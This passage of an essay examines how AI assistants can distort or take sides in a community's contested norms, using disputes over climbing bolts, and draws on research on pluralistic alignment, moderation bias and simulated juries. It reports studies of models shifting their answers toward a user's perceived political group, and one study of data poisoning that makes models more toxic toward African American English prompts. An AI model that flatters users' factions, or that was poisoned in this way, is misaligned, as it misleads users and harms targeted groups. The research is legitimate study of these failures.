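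What people say about a norm changes next, but much of this talk never changes what they do. In 1967, four years before Stannard's logbook, Royal Robbins climbed a new route in Yosemite using only nuts and wrote about it for other climbers. His articles had little obvious effect at first. An assistant would have been years early if it had treated them as the new norm, but they were the best available warning of the change.

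Sanctions are harder to interpret. If climbers chop more bolts this year than last, they may be defending the norm more firmly, or more people may be breaking it. The assistant can learn more from the share of violations that draw a reaction, and from who reacts, than from the number of reactions. If only climbers who started in the 1980s still complain, the norm may disappear as they retire, a process *A theory of appropriateness* calls cohort replacement.

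Guidebooks go years between editions, so they lag behind changes in norms, and formal rules can lag further. Climbers at Tensleep Canyon were organising against manufactured holds in 2018, and the Forest Service was still developing its plan in 2026. Carter and colleagues quote earlier researchers who advised land managers to update their plans often because climbers' attitudes can change over a fairly short period. Online communities can revise a written rule much faster, as Matplotlib and Wikipedia did, but old copies of the rule stay in circulation.

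*A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that new legislation can trigger a change in norms, though such laws often result from attitudes that have already shifted. But when the law on straying cattle changed in Shasta County, ranchers carried on much as before. A new regulation is therefore a good reason for an assistant to check whether the norm has changed, but not enough evidence to report that it has.

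### How an assistant's answers affect the change

An assistant that many climbers consult can slow or speed up a change in norms. Threshold models, the family that Andreoni and colleagues tested, show how. Suppose a cliff has ten regulars. The first will accept an extra bolt whatever the others think, the second will if one other person does, the third if two others do, and so on. If they all know how many have changed their minds, acceptance spreads one person at a time to all ten.

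Now suppose the second regular asks an assistant whose information is a year old, and it replies that nobody there accepts extra bolts. She keeps to the old rule, and so does everyone after her, although nine of the ten would otherwise have changed their minds. If the assistant instead says that climbers increasingly accept bolts, and the sixth regular takes this to mean at least five people, he will change his mind before five people have. The next visitor who asks around would then find more support for bolts, partly because of what the assistant said.

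Exaggerating the penalties could have a similar effect to stale information. Participants in the experiments by Andreoni and colleagues penalized nonconformity too heavily even without AI. An assistant that has read about the worst disputes might warn every visiting climber that locals may chop her bolt and shun her. This could make climbers more afraid to question the rule than the locals' behaviour warrants.

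*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) conjectures that groups of agents that act by completing familiar patterns will tend to keep their established norms, and that newcomers will adopt them. Language models complete patterns in text, much of it old, so the conjecture is a reason to expect that AI would more often preserve norms. The Llama 3.1 agents that spontaneously dropped a convention are a counterexample, but their convention was a name for an object, which is a much weaker commitment than a norm that people enforce.

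The evidence so far comes from laboratory games, simulations and theory, and none of it measures how assistants have affected a real community's norms. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that people's behaviour can alter a machine's later responses, which can then alter what people expect of one another. They recommend that researchers track both the responses and the expectations over many rounds. At a climbing area, that would mean recording what assistants tell visitors and what the regulars think before and after that advice.

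The assistant can also reduce its own influence. It could tell the visitor that a 2019 guidebook opposes extra bolts, that two climbers argued for them online last spring, and that it has found nothing more recent. She would then know that the question may be open and whom to ask. When the assistant searches the forums again, it should give no weight to posts that merely repeat what an assistant said, since otherwise it would be counting its own old answer as new evidence of what climbers think.

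## How can an AI end up favouring one faction?

An assistant can take sides without anybody designing it to. Suppose the visitor's cliff has 100 regulars, 50 who would accept the extra bolt and 50 who wouldn't. If most of what the assistant has read came from opponents of the bolt, it could tell her that the locals are against it. It could also decide that she sounds like a sport climber and tell her that they are in favour.

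Most of the evidence on how an AI can end up favouring one faction comes from research on politics, online moderation and everyday chatbot use. Research on climbing shows that factions exist and that guidebooks and magazines give a partial picture of them. The effect on an assistant's answers about bolts is inferred from the other settings.

### When one side writes more

People often keep quiet when they think most of their group disagrees with them. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed members of twelve political subreddits about contentious topics and got 439 responses. The survey covered only topics that members considered acceptable to discuss, so the results don't include silence about views that a subreddit forbids. Members who believed they were in the minority stayed silent 72.1 per cent of the time and were half as likely to post as members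 who believed they were in the majority.

Whether people post depends on which view they believe most others hold, and they can be wrong. Suppose all 100 regulars think most of them oppose new bolts. If they behave like the people in the survey, about 28 opponents will post their views but only 14 supporters will. An assistant that learned from the climbers' forum would wrongly infer that opponents outnumber supporters two to one.

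Zhao and her co-authors also found that about 74.4 per cent of the links shared on r/politics leaned liberal, but only 58.6 per cent of active members described themselves as liberal. Silence may not explain the whole gap, because members can link only to approved news outlets. A view can also seem more common than it is because a few highly visible users hold it, an effect that *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) describes as the "majority illusion".

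Some of what a model reads about a group comes from people outside it, and the text rarely records who wrote it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested whether models portray groups the way outsiders do, using 3,200 people and four models from 2023. Some people answered questions as themselves, others imitated a group they didn't belong to, and the models answered as members of 16 demographic groups. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the models' answers about life with impaired vision were closer to the imitations than to the answers from people with impaired vision. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

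The models are old, and the effect disappeared on narrower tasks such as judging whether a phrase was offensive. But Wang and colleagues expect the problem to persist in models that learn in the same way. They also found that the models gave less varied answers than real members of a group did. They trace this to training that rewards a model for predicting the most likely words, which seldom express a minority's view.

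If the visitor asked her assistant what traditional climbers think, it might describe people who enjoy danger and look down on anyone who doesn't, which may well be what sport climbers write about them. It could leave out Stewart Green's reason for valuing Pikes Peak, that climbers there must find their own way.

### When outsiders do the judging

Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. According to the PRISM alignment project, which gathered feedback from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, the early ratings came from a narrow and unrepresentative set of crowdworkers. Raters who have never climbed could side with one faction on bolts without knowing that climbers disagree about them.

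Online moderation is a better-documented case of outsiders' norms replacing a community's own. People targeted by a slur sometimes reclaim it and use it with one another as a sign of pride or friendship. Whether they accept the word depends on who is speaking and how, but moderation software has often enforced something closer to the blanket ban an outsider might impose.

AI systems have also favoured some dialects over others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research from 2019 in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. When researchers told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the raters were less likely to call it offensive. Part of the bias therefore came from raters applying their own standard of politeness to other people's speech.

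*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, from both members of those groups and outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of the posts. Outsiders more often called a post toxic, but they tended to miss harm in posts about Asian people.

OpenAI's moderation tool matched the members' judgement on 63.6 per cent of test posts. A small Llama model did so on 64.3 per cent before the researchers trained it on different sets of ratings.

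| Ratings used for training | Agreement with members |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
| Both, by majority vote | 74.9% |
| Members' | 75.2% |

Most of the gain came from training on ratings of any kind. In a test of 669 posts, training on members' ratings got about two more right than training on the combined set. The test favoured members' ratings because it also used them as the right answers, and the posts were machine-written. The result supports asking members, but it doesn't show that this fixes much of the problem.

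A developer who asks members also has to decide which ones. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge 300 posts containing slurs that some members have reclaimed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement between raters ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, depending on the slur. Only 21 people finished the task, and the researchers recruited them through AI research networks, so we can't infer from the study what the communities think. The disagreement is still a good reason not to let a handful of members speak for everyone.

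Raters judged each post twice, first assuming that its author belonged to the community and then that the author didn't. Chance and colleagues compared the share of raters who would report the post with its score from Perspective API, an older moderation tool. For the slur against Black people, the average gap was 0.14 when raters assumed the author was an outsider and 0.42 when they assumed the author was Black. The tool therefore scored these posts more as if outsiders had written them.

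Newer systems have not solved this. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems, including GPT-4o, on the same posts. The systems' agreement with the majority of raters ranged from slightly below chance to 0.30 on a similar scale. A program that labelled every post as reclaimed use would have been right 59 per cent of the time. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers gave them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

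The test was harsh in some respects. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, but its developers built it to check requests to chatbots. The raters also barely agreed with each other, so a majority vote was an unreliable standard.

The definitions changed the models' wording more than their judgement. Models repeated the definitions' vocabulary in their explanations, whichever label they chose. ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, improved its score from 0.45 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect, by becoming more lenient towards derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones. An assistant given a definition of retro-bolting might likewise start mentioning the first ascensionist in every answer without getting better at recognising when climbers would object.

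Moderation software could also favour one side of a climbing forum's dispute over bolts. If a climber writes that he will "chop" (remove) every bolt on a route, the software may mistake the term for a violent threat and delete the post. Supporters of the bolts have no equally alarming word for drilling. The software would therefore remove more posts from one side, and the next model trained on the forum would learn from the remaining posts.

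### When training favours the typical answer

Even balanced ratings can produce a one-sided assistant. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters tend to prefer familiar text, which pushes a model towards its most typical answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises evidence that this happens even when the answers are equally correct, and that collecting more ratings doesn't remove the effect.

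At the cliff, this would make the forum's imbalance worse. The regulars are evenly split over the bolt, but suppose the model starts with odds of two to one that the locals oppose it. If training cubes those odds (the exponent is invented), they become eight to one, and the assistant tells about 89 per cent of visitors that the locals are against the bolt.

A model may be able to describe a division of opinion that its answers don't reflect. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts that called for an even spread of answers. Models gave the same option more than 94 per cent of the time. So an assistant might correctly report a split to a visitor who asked how opinion divides, but give the same side's answer to everyone who asked for a yes or no.

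That suggests the easy precaution of asking the model for the spread of answers. *Verbalized Sampling* has the model list several answers with a probability for each. This can recover disagreement that the model has learned about, but it can't correct the forum's two-to-one count. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models have the opposite problem, giving answers that are too varied, and that further training can move either kind of model towards the right spread.

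### When everyone gets the same answer

A visitor who asks one person in the car park may well hear one faction's view. The next visitor will probably ask someone else, so over a season the mistakes partly cancel out. If every visitor asks the same assistant, the mistakes don't cancel out, because it is likely to give them all the same faction's view.

Switching to another company's assistant may not help much. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave more than 70 models open-ended requests and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between different models' answers was 71 to 82 per cent. They also found that reward models, which score answers during training, matched human ratings less well where individual raters' preferences diverged, as preferences do on the bolt question.

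The similarity figures probably overstate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that two answers to the same request will look alike even if their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs passed the original study's threshold for near-identical answers. Nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be. Some real uniformity remains, because pairs in the original study passed the threshold two or three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the responses used a river.

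In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed 15,000 people in five countries several answers to everyday requests, written to express different values, and asked which they preferred. Their preferences varied widely within each country. The English answers of 21 models leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41 per cent of people's preference scores.

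This also limits what a developer can learn from ratings. If someone mentions a bereavement and every candidate reply is secular, a religious rater cannot show that she wanted a mention of faith. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, none of four replies from one model expressed traditional values, or none put security first. Similarly, if four candidate answers about the bolt all explain how to get permission, a climber who thinks the visitor should leave the route alone can only pick the least bad one.

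Zhang, Milli and their co-authors had more success when they asked one model to write four replies that reflected diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 per cent. Models learned people's differing preferences better from these sets than from independent replies by 21 models. The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

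### When the assistant agrees with the user

An assistant that adapts to each user can end up favouring whichever faction that user belongs to. Tests of models' political opinions have often used multiple-choice questions, which don't show whether answers change when users describe themselves. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 450 political dilemmas, along with a description of the user's political group but no opinion from the user. All 13 models moved towards the view they associated with that group.

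The size of the shift varied widely between models. On a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), the gap between answers to right-leaning and left-leaning users was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 and 4.0 for Mistral Small 3.2. Kimi K2.5 moved slightly away from opinions that users stated outright, so a test of stated opinions alone would have missed the problem.

These answers also looked fairly balanced. Three models judged them, including two of the 13 being tested, and rated 30 per cent as treating one position as the only defensible one. That compares with 18 per cent when the model knew nothing about the user and 38 per cent when the user stated an opinion. However, the experiment asked for opinions on American politics. A question about what the locals expect has a factual answer, so a model may have less room to adjust its answer to please the user.

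Suppose, though, that an AI has room to adjust its account of a cliff's norms to the person asking. A visitor mentions that she learned to climb in a gym, and the AI tells her that the regulars are relaxed about new bolts. The next day it tells a man who has climbed since 1985 that they value the old style. Both arrive believing that the regulars agree with them, and neither has a reason to check.

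The wording of a question may reveal a user's sympathies as much as a biography does. The visitor could ask about "retro-bolting" or about "adding a bolt for safety", and each phrase is used more by one side. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) sets out a test that varies contested terms, loaded premises and the user's background separately. A developer could run the same test on climbing questions and check that the reported norm stays the same, even if the advice changes.

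### Asking members directly

If the written record is lopsided, a developer can ask community members directly. In 2023, Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Google DeepMind's STELA project held discussions with four underrepresented groups in the United States. Community Alignment and *ModelCitizens* have since gathered judgements on a much larger scale, but they sample by country and broad identity, and a representative sample of Americans might not include anyone who climbs at the visitor's cliff.

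A local version would be small enough for one faction to dominate. Whoever decides who counts as a regular or writes the questions can shape the result before anyone answers. The Pikes Peak survey, for example, left out the question that divided the two sides. *Full-Stack Alignment* adds that values stored as plain text are open to capture by slogans. Both factions could sign a statement that climbers should respect the rock, then cite it against each other.

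If the assistant gives a source and a date for each norm, the visitor can see whose view it is as well as whether it may be outdated. The visitor would then learn that a former president of the local organisation opposed new bolts in a 2021 post, instead of hearing that "locals don't add bolts". The assistant could also notice that a dozen forum posts all repeat one guidebook, and count them as one source.

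Attribution makes a bias easier to see, but the people who write the most still supply most of the sources. A faction could also publish more pages, or plant text for models to train on. In a related experiment, *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) found that a small amount of poisoned data made models' output more toxic when prompts were in African American English, while output for standard English prompts was comparatively unaffected. A developer who tested only in standard English could easily miss the increase in toxicity.

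Naming sources can also make quiet members less likely to speak, because they already fear how others will react. Private surveys are a better way to reach them. The assistant could cite the survey, its date and the number of replies without naming anyone. Forum moderators can also help. Zhao and colleagues found that people were more willing to post minority views in subreddits they saw as diverse, and less willing where moderation was stricter, though neither finding shows cause and effect.

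Someone could hand out anonymous questionnaires at the cliff on randomly chosen days, including weekdays. This would reach people who never post online, but it would over-represent those who climb most often, and a faction that heard about it could bring friends to fill one in. Using the local organisation's membership list would avoid that problem but leave out everyone who hasn't joined. The organisation might also be reluctant to ask its members, for fear of reviving old tensions.

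A small survey can also, by chance, show a majority where none exists. If the 100 regulars are evenly split and 20 of them reply at random, at least 13 of the 20 will be on the same side about one time in five. An assistant that reported only the winning side would again be favouring a faction, even though the survey was fair.

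## What should an AI do when the community is divided?

Even an assistant with an accurate and balanced picture of the climbers' views has to decide what to tell the visitor. It could use whatever method the climbers prefer for settling disagreements about bolts, but climbers in Utah disagreed about the method too when researchers asked them.

### What climbers in Utah said

In 2018 Carter and colleagues ran an online survey with the Salt Lake Climbers Alliance and got 799 responses. The survey included a statement that climbers may add bolts while replacing old hardware if this makes a climb safer, which is almost exactly what the visitor plans to do. Other statements were about who should decide.

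| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bolt should replace an old piton if there is no other protection nearby | 511 | 151 | 48 |
| Adding bolts for safety when replacing old hardware is acceptable | 372 | 191 | 149 |
| Bolts should move if this makes a route more enjoyable, though not necessarily safer | 148 | 273 | 286 |
| The first ascensionist should always have the first and last word | 233 | 205 | 266 |
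| Protection should change if a majority of local climbers think it should | 361 | 191 | 150 |
| A majority should have more influence than a more experienced minority | 169 | 275 | 257 |

Just over half of those who answered accepted extra bolts for safety, and about as many thought a local majority should be able to change a route's protection. But only 169 of 701 would let a majority outweigh a more experienced minority, so at least 192 of the 361 who supported majority rule didn't support it in that case.

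The wording may explain some of this. The statement about local majorities included the claim that the norm against adding bolts is "outdated", so anyone who supported both voting and the norm had no good answer. The statement about first ascensionists included the word "always", so a climber who thinks people need only consult the first ascensionist could reasonably disagree.

The alliance emailed 20,000 addresses, but only 456 people followed the link, and many other respondents came through social media or partner organisations. Carter and colleagues call the respondents a convenience sample and warn against generalising from it. The survey is good evidence that climbers in one area disagree both about bolts and about who should decide, but it can't show what share of Utah's climbers want more bolts.

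They still disagreed in March 2024, when the alliance brought ninety people together to discuss how to develop and maintain routes. According to the Salt Lake Climbers Alliance's *Recap*, some route developers thought it was fine to move bolts to improve a route, while others thought nobody should ever alter one. Some wanted to ask the original developer first, though some of the original developers have died. The meeting also discussed whether a route belongs to its developer, the community, the land manager or no one.

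### Four ways to decide about one bolt

Suppose the regulars at the visitor's cliff divide as the survey's respondents did. Of 100 regulars, 52 accept the extra bolt, 21 object and 27 don't mind either way. The assistant could follow the majority, the most experienced climbers or the first ascensionist, or it could oppose any change that lacks a consensus. The table applies these rules to three versions of the case.

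| Rule | First ascensionist and veterans object | First ascensionist agrees, veterans object | First ascensionist objects, veterans agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of regulars | Add the bolt | Add the bolt | Add the bolt |
| Most experienced climbers | Leave the gap | Leave the gap | Add the bolt |
| First ascensionist | Leave the gap | Add the bolt | Leave the gap |
| No change without consensus | Leave the gap | Leave the gap | Leave the gap |

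No two rules give the same answers in all three cases. In the first case, people who want the bolt get it under majority rule but not under the other three. Anyone who knows how the climbers are divided can therefore predict which faction a rule will favour, and an assistant that chooses a rule sides with that faction, intentionally or not.

Having the climbers vote on which rule to use would assume majority rule from the start. They might also vote against majority rule, since more Utah respondents opposed letting a majority outweigh an experienced minority than supported it. Even whether extra bolts have majority support depends on who is counted. The 372 supporters are 52 per cent of those who answered the question, 47 per cent of everyone who took the survey, and 71 per cent of those who took a side.

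A strict consensus rule would stop climbers from replacing a useless old piton with a bolt, because 48 respondents objected even to that. Sometimes there is also no way to leave a route unchanged. A piton broke on C'est la Vie, a route in Colorado's Eldorado Canyon. In *Eldo*, a Mountain Project discussion, one climber objected to a bolt because he thought replacements there had to be "like for like". The reply was that someone had tried and failed to place another piton, and that the break had already changed the climbing. The community could restore the protection with a bolt or vote to accept the route as it now was.

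### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

AI researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for the goal of reflecting a range of human values instead of a single averaged view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of it.

In Overton pluralism, a model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. In steerable pluralism, someone specifies a value or a group's perspective, and the model gives an answer that follows from it. In distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and a group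 *g*, this means

*P*(model answers *y* to *x*) ≈ *P*(a member of *g* answers *y* to *x*).

These forms help an adviser more than an agent that has to act.

| Form | What it offers an adviser | What it offers an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | A list of the views that climbers hold | A list of who might object, but no decision |
| Steerable | An explanation of how one faction sees the bolt | A decision, once somebody has chosen the faction |
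| Distributional | An estimate of how many climbers hold each view | A random choice that matches opinion over many cases |

The visitor's assistant could follow Overton pluralism and explain why some climbers would add the bolt and others wouldn't. Sorensen and colleagues warn that this can create false balance by making a rare view look as common as a popular one. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, so the assistant would tell the visitor that about half the regulars at the cliff accept the bolt and about a fifth object.

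Taken literally, distributional pluralism would be a strange way to advise people. If 100 visitors asked about the bolt, the assistant would tell about 52 of them that it was fine and 21 that it wasn't, and none of them would learn that the climbers disagree. An agent that followed it would drill on some routes and not on others, for no reason that anyone at a particular cliff could accept. Sorensen and colleagues consider distributional pluralism better suited to tasks such as simulating a survey.

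Steering gives an agent a definite instruction, but somebody has to choose which view the agent follows. The visitor would probably pick the one that allows her bolt, and the developer, by choosing, would settle a dispute among climbers it has never met.

A model can also report the overall split correctly but misstate each faction's views. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size. To apply it to bolts, suppose 80 per cent of sport climbers and 20 per cent of traditional climbers accept the extra bolt. A model that reversed the two figures would still correctly report that half of all climbers accept it. The visitor might then write to traditional climbers expecting their support, when most of them do not accept the bolt.

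### How well models represent disagreement

Models often miss many of the views people hold. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues asked 1,208 Americans about 60 contentious questions. Each participant wrote a view on three of the questions, rated eight models' answers, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers grouped participants who voted similarly, and counted a group's view as covered if its members gave a model's answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for representing them.

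On average, the models covered about 39 per cent of the views on a question. Pooling the best answers from all eight raised this to 69 per cent. When the researchers weighted each view by how many people held it, seven of the eight models scored lower than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest this may be partly because large groups contain people who disagree about whether an answer represents them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, for instance, describes a 2026 method that trains even a small model to cover several perspectives in one answer.

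An answer can look neutral without covering many views. Among the seven models that also had political slant ratings from an earlier study, those that covered more views tended to look more slanted (a correlation of −0.41), although seven models are too few to establish a pattern. If an assistant told the visitor only to respect local ethics, neither faction could accuse it of bias, but she would learn nothing about what either faction thinks.

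The assistant may also mention fewer views once it knows what the visitor wants. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana et al., 2026) compared models' answers with the opinions in about 1,200 Reddit threads. The answers covered fewer of those opinions when the user revealed a belief, and the models were poor at ranking opinions by popularity. Reddit's users aren't typical of the public, but as a precaution the assistant could list the climbers' views before it considers the visitor's own opinion, and use a survey instead of guessing how many climbers hold each view.

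Researchers disagree about whether standard alignment training makes this harder. Sorensen and colleagues found that models usually matched the spread of people's survey answers less closely after alignment training than before. For Google's Gemma model and American respondents, the distance between the two spreads grew from 0.36 to 0.52, where zero is a perfect match. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes much of the apparent loss of variety in longer answers to the removal of irrelevant and unhelpful content. It also finds that aligned models tend to combine in one answer what a model without alignment training would spread over several. If that is right, alignment training could make a model better at describing climbers' range of views in a single answer, while making it worse at reproducing that range across many answers.

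None of this research tests norms as local as those at a single cliff. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found none that met their criteria for testing whether a model covers the range of views within a single country or subgroup. Researchers who study steering also often check only the final answers. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models follow an organisation's own policy when making decisions. In one area, models that differed greatly in how faithfully they followed the policy's reasoning were about equally accurate. An assistant could similarly give the same answers as traditional climbers on familiar routes, but for different reasons, and then go wrong on an unusual route.

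### Simulated juries

Jury learning produces a decision and requires someone to state openly whose opinions count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used a large set of online comments that many people had rated for toxicity to train a model that predicts how each individual rater would judge a new comment. A moderator then sets the makeup of a twelve-person jury, choosing, for example, how many jurors should be women or conservatives. The system draws 100 juries with that makeup, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and takes the median of the 100 averages.

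The system's predictions of individual ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everybody. A version given only each person's group memberships was off by 0.81. Similarly, being told that someone is a traditional climber might help an assistant only a little in predicting that person's view of a particular bolt.

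Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to design juries. The 16 juries they analysed reversed an average of 13.6 per cent of the standard model's decisions, mostly on comments the original raters had disagreed about more. The choice of jurors therefore matters most in cases like the visitor's.

Suppose eight in ten newer climbers and three in ten veterans would accept the bolt (the numbers are invented). A jury of five newer climbers and seven veterans would give it 6.1 of 12 votes on average, a narrow majority. Replacing one newer climber with a veteran lowers that to 5.6, short of a majority. The system can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, and reporting that change would be useful here. If the visitor knew that the answer depended on one seat, she would be less likely to treat it as the climbers' decision.

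The way a system combines the jurors' opinions matters too. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for scoring an option when *n* jurors give it the values *u*₁ to *u*ₙ:

*w* = [(*u*₁^(1−*α*) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−*α*)) / *n*]^(1/(1−*α*))

A higher *α* gives more weight to the least satisfied jurors. When *α* is 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* values and takes the *n*th root. Suppose seven of ten jurors value the bolt at 10 and the gap at 4, while the other three value the bolt at 1 and the gap at 10.

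| How the system combines the values | Add the bolt | Leave the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*α* = 0) | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| Geometric mean (*α* = 1) | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Least satisfied juror (*α* → ∞) | 1 | 4 |

The same ten people would add the bolt under the first formula and leave the gap under the other two. By choosing *α*, the designer therefore decides how far a majority may override a minority, a question the Utah climbers disagreed about.

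Jury learning also needs a lot of data. More than 11,000 people rated the comments in the test data, while a cliff may have 100 regulars, few of whom have ever judged a proposed bolt. A developer could have a language model play the jurors instead, but *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found that simulated jurors in criminal cases stuck to their first impressions and favoured defendants they had an affinity with. Neither system lets jurors talk to one another, so neither can predict whether climbers would change their minds at a meeting. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a company could use a simulated jury to avoid blame for its own decisions.

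### What the assistant can do

The assistant can start by telling the visitor that about half the regulars accept extra bolts, that several veterans and the first ascensionist object, and that the climbers haven't agreed whose view should decide. Without that last point, she might take "about half accept it" as permission. Even Access Fund doesn't usually take sides on style. Its *10 of the Gnarliest Local Ethic Debates on Mountain Project* advises visitors to follow local norms, but says these can be "clear as mud".

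The assistant can help with the rusted bolts straight away. *Best Practices Establishing New Climbing Routes and Anchor Maintenance*, the Washington Climbers Coalition's guidance, recommends reusing the old hole for each new bolt where this is reasonable and reliable. It allows a new hole if a replacement bolt needs one, so the visitor may have to drill a little even if she adds no protection. An agent could order the hardware and record which bolts she replaced.

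For the gap, the assistant should first consider options she can undo. She could hang a rope from the top of the cliff, if she can reach it safely, or choose another route. An agent could add a note to the online guide warning climbers about the long stretch without protection, which anyone can later edit or delete. A bolt is much harder to undo. The Salt Lake Climbers Alliance's *Anchor Replacement Handbook and Assessment* (2020) has sections on removing bolts and patching abandoned holes, but patching only fills the hole and doesn't restore the rock.

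A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to wait. Let *p* be the chance that the climbers will eventually approve the bolt, *b* the benefit of having it for one season, and *H* the harm done by a hole that they end up rejecting. If they take *n* seasons to decide, waiting is better when

(1 − *p*)*H* > *nb*.

With even odds of approval and an answer within one season, the visitor should wait if an unwanted hole is more than twice as bad as a season without the bolt. If the answer takes ten seasons, the hole has to be more than twenty times as bad to justify waiting. The factions also disagree about *b* and *H*, so the formula doesn't make the decision neutral. Some traditional climbers would say the bolt makes the route worse, which would make *b* negative and leave no reason to hurry. Someone who expects a death on the route would give *b* a very large value.

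### Does caution favour one side?

Waiting, like following the strictest answer, favours the bolt's opponents, who can block it just by keeping the argument going. An assistant therefore shouldn't describe waiting as neutral. It can argue that a mistaken delay is easier to correct than a mistaken bolt, since climbers can still add a bolt next year but can't restore drilled rock.

The same caution can also protect bolts. If a climber asked for help removing bolts that others had placed, the assistant should tell him to leave them alone while people disagree. But this rewards whoever acts first, because someone who drills at night creates a new status quo that a cautious assistant would then defend. To avoid this, the assistant could treat a recent change that nobody discussed as part of the dispute, and refuse to help either side build on it. It would have to decide what counts as recent,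 and the two sides on Pikes Peak might well have disagreed about that too.

Caution is fairer if people have a real way to change things. The Action Committee for Eldorado, which considers proposals for fixed hardware in Eldorado Canyon, voted at one meeting on seven applications, including four for new routes and two to remove old pitons. Either faction can use a process like that. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing ... quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI designers should expect moral disagreements to persist and concentrate on managing them. People often obey a ruling they dislike because they accept the procedure behind it. An assistant can help the visitor write a good application without deciding whether the bolt is a good idea. If no such procedure exists, or one side rejects it, the assistant can only help her ask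 people individually.

### Does asking people make the assistant useless?

An assistant that answers a visitor's every question by telling her to ask the locals hasn't helped her. Asking also takes time. At Joshua Tree National Park in California, the National Park Service takes an average of one month to approve a climbing bolt, and can take six, so a visitor on a week's holiday would be home before she had an answer.

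It also takes up other people's time. According to the Central Wasatch Commission's *Short Term Projects Grant Program Highlight Salt Lake Climbers Alliance*, the Salt Lake Climbers Alliance's crews maintained more than 1,200 bolts across 27 climbing areas in 2025, or about 23 a week. If they had to consult someone about each bolt, they would maintain far fewer. The alliance wants to involve original developers in decisions about their routes, but says it can do so only as its resources allow. Assistants that sent it every visitor's question could overwhelm it, much as AI-written code can overwhelm volunteers who maintain software.

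The assistant should therefore make these requests only for acts that are both disputed and hard to undo. The extra bolt meets that test, but most of what the visitor needs doesn't, including which bolts suit the rock and how to remove the rusted ones. Before asking, the assistant can check whether and when the organisation answered the same question about that route. If several visitors want the same bolt, the assistant can help them send one proposal with the reasons and a photograph of the gap, so that the organisation has to consider the question only once.

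## Why should an AI defer to local norms, and when should it not?

Suppose the local organisation considers the visitor's proposal and every regular opposes it. The assistant now knows the norm, but it still has to decide whether to follow it. Most people would say it should respect the climbers' wishes about a bolt. They would answer differently about the California surfers who were also enforcing a local norm, and whom outsiders accused of slashing tyres to keep a public beach to themselves.

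### The case for deference

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, begin by describing an assumption that they think many AI safety researchers make, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from coercion would eventually agree on a single ethics. If so, an AI could aim at whatever they would agree on. One well-known proposal of this kind, Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, would have an AI pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

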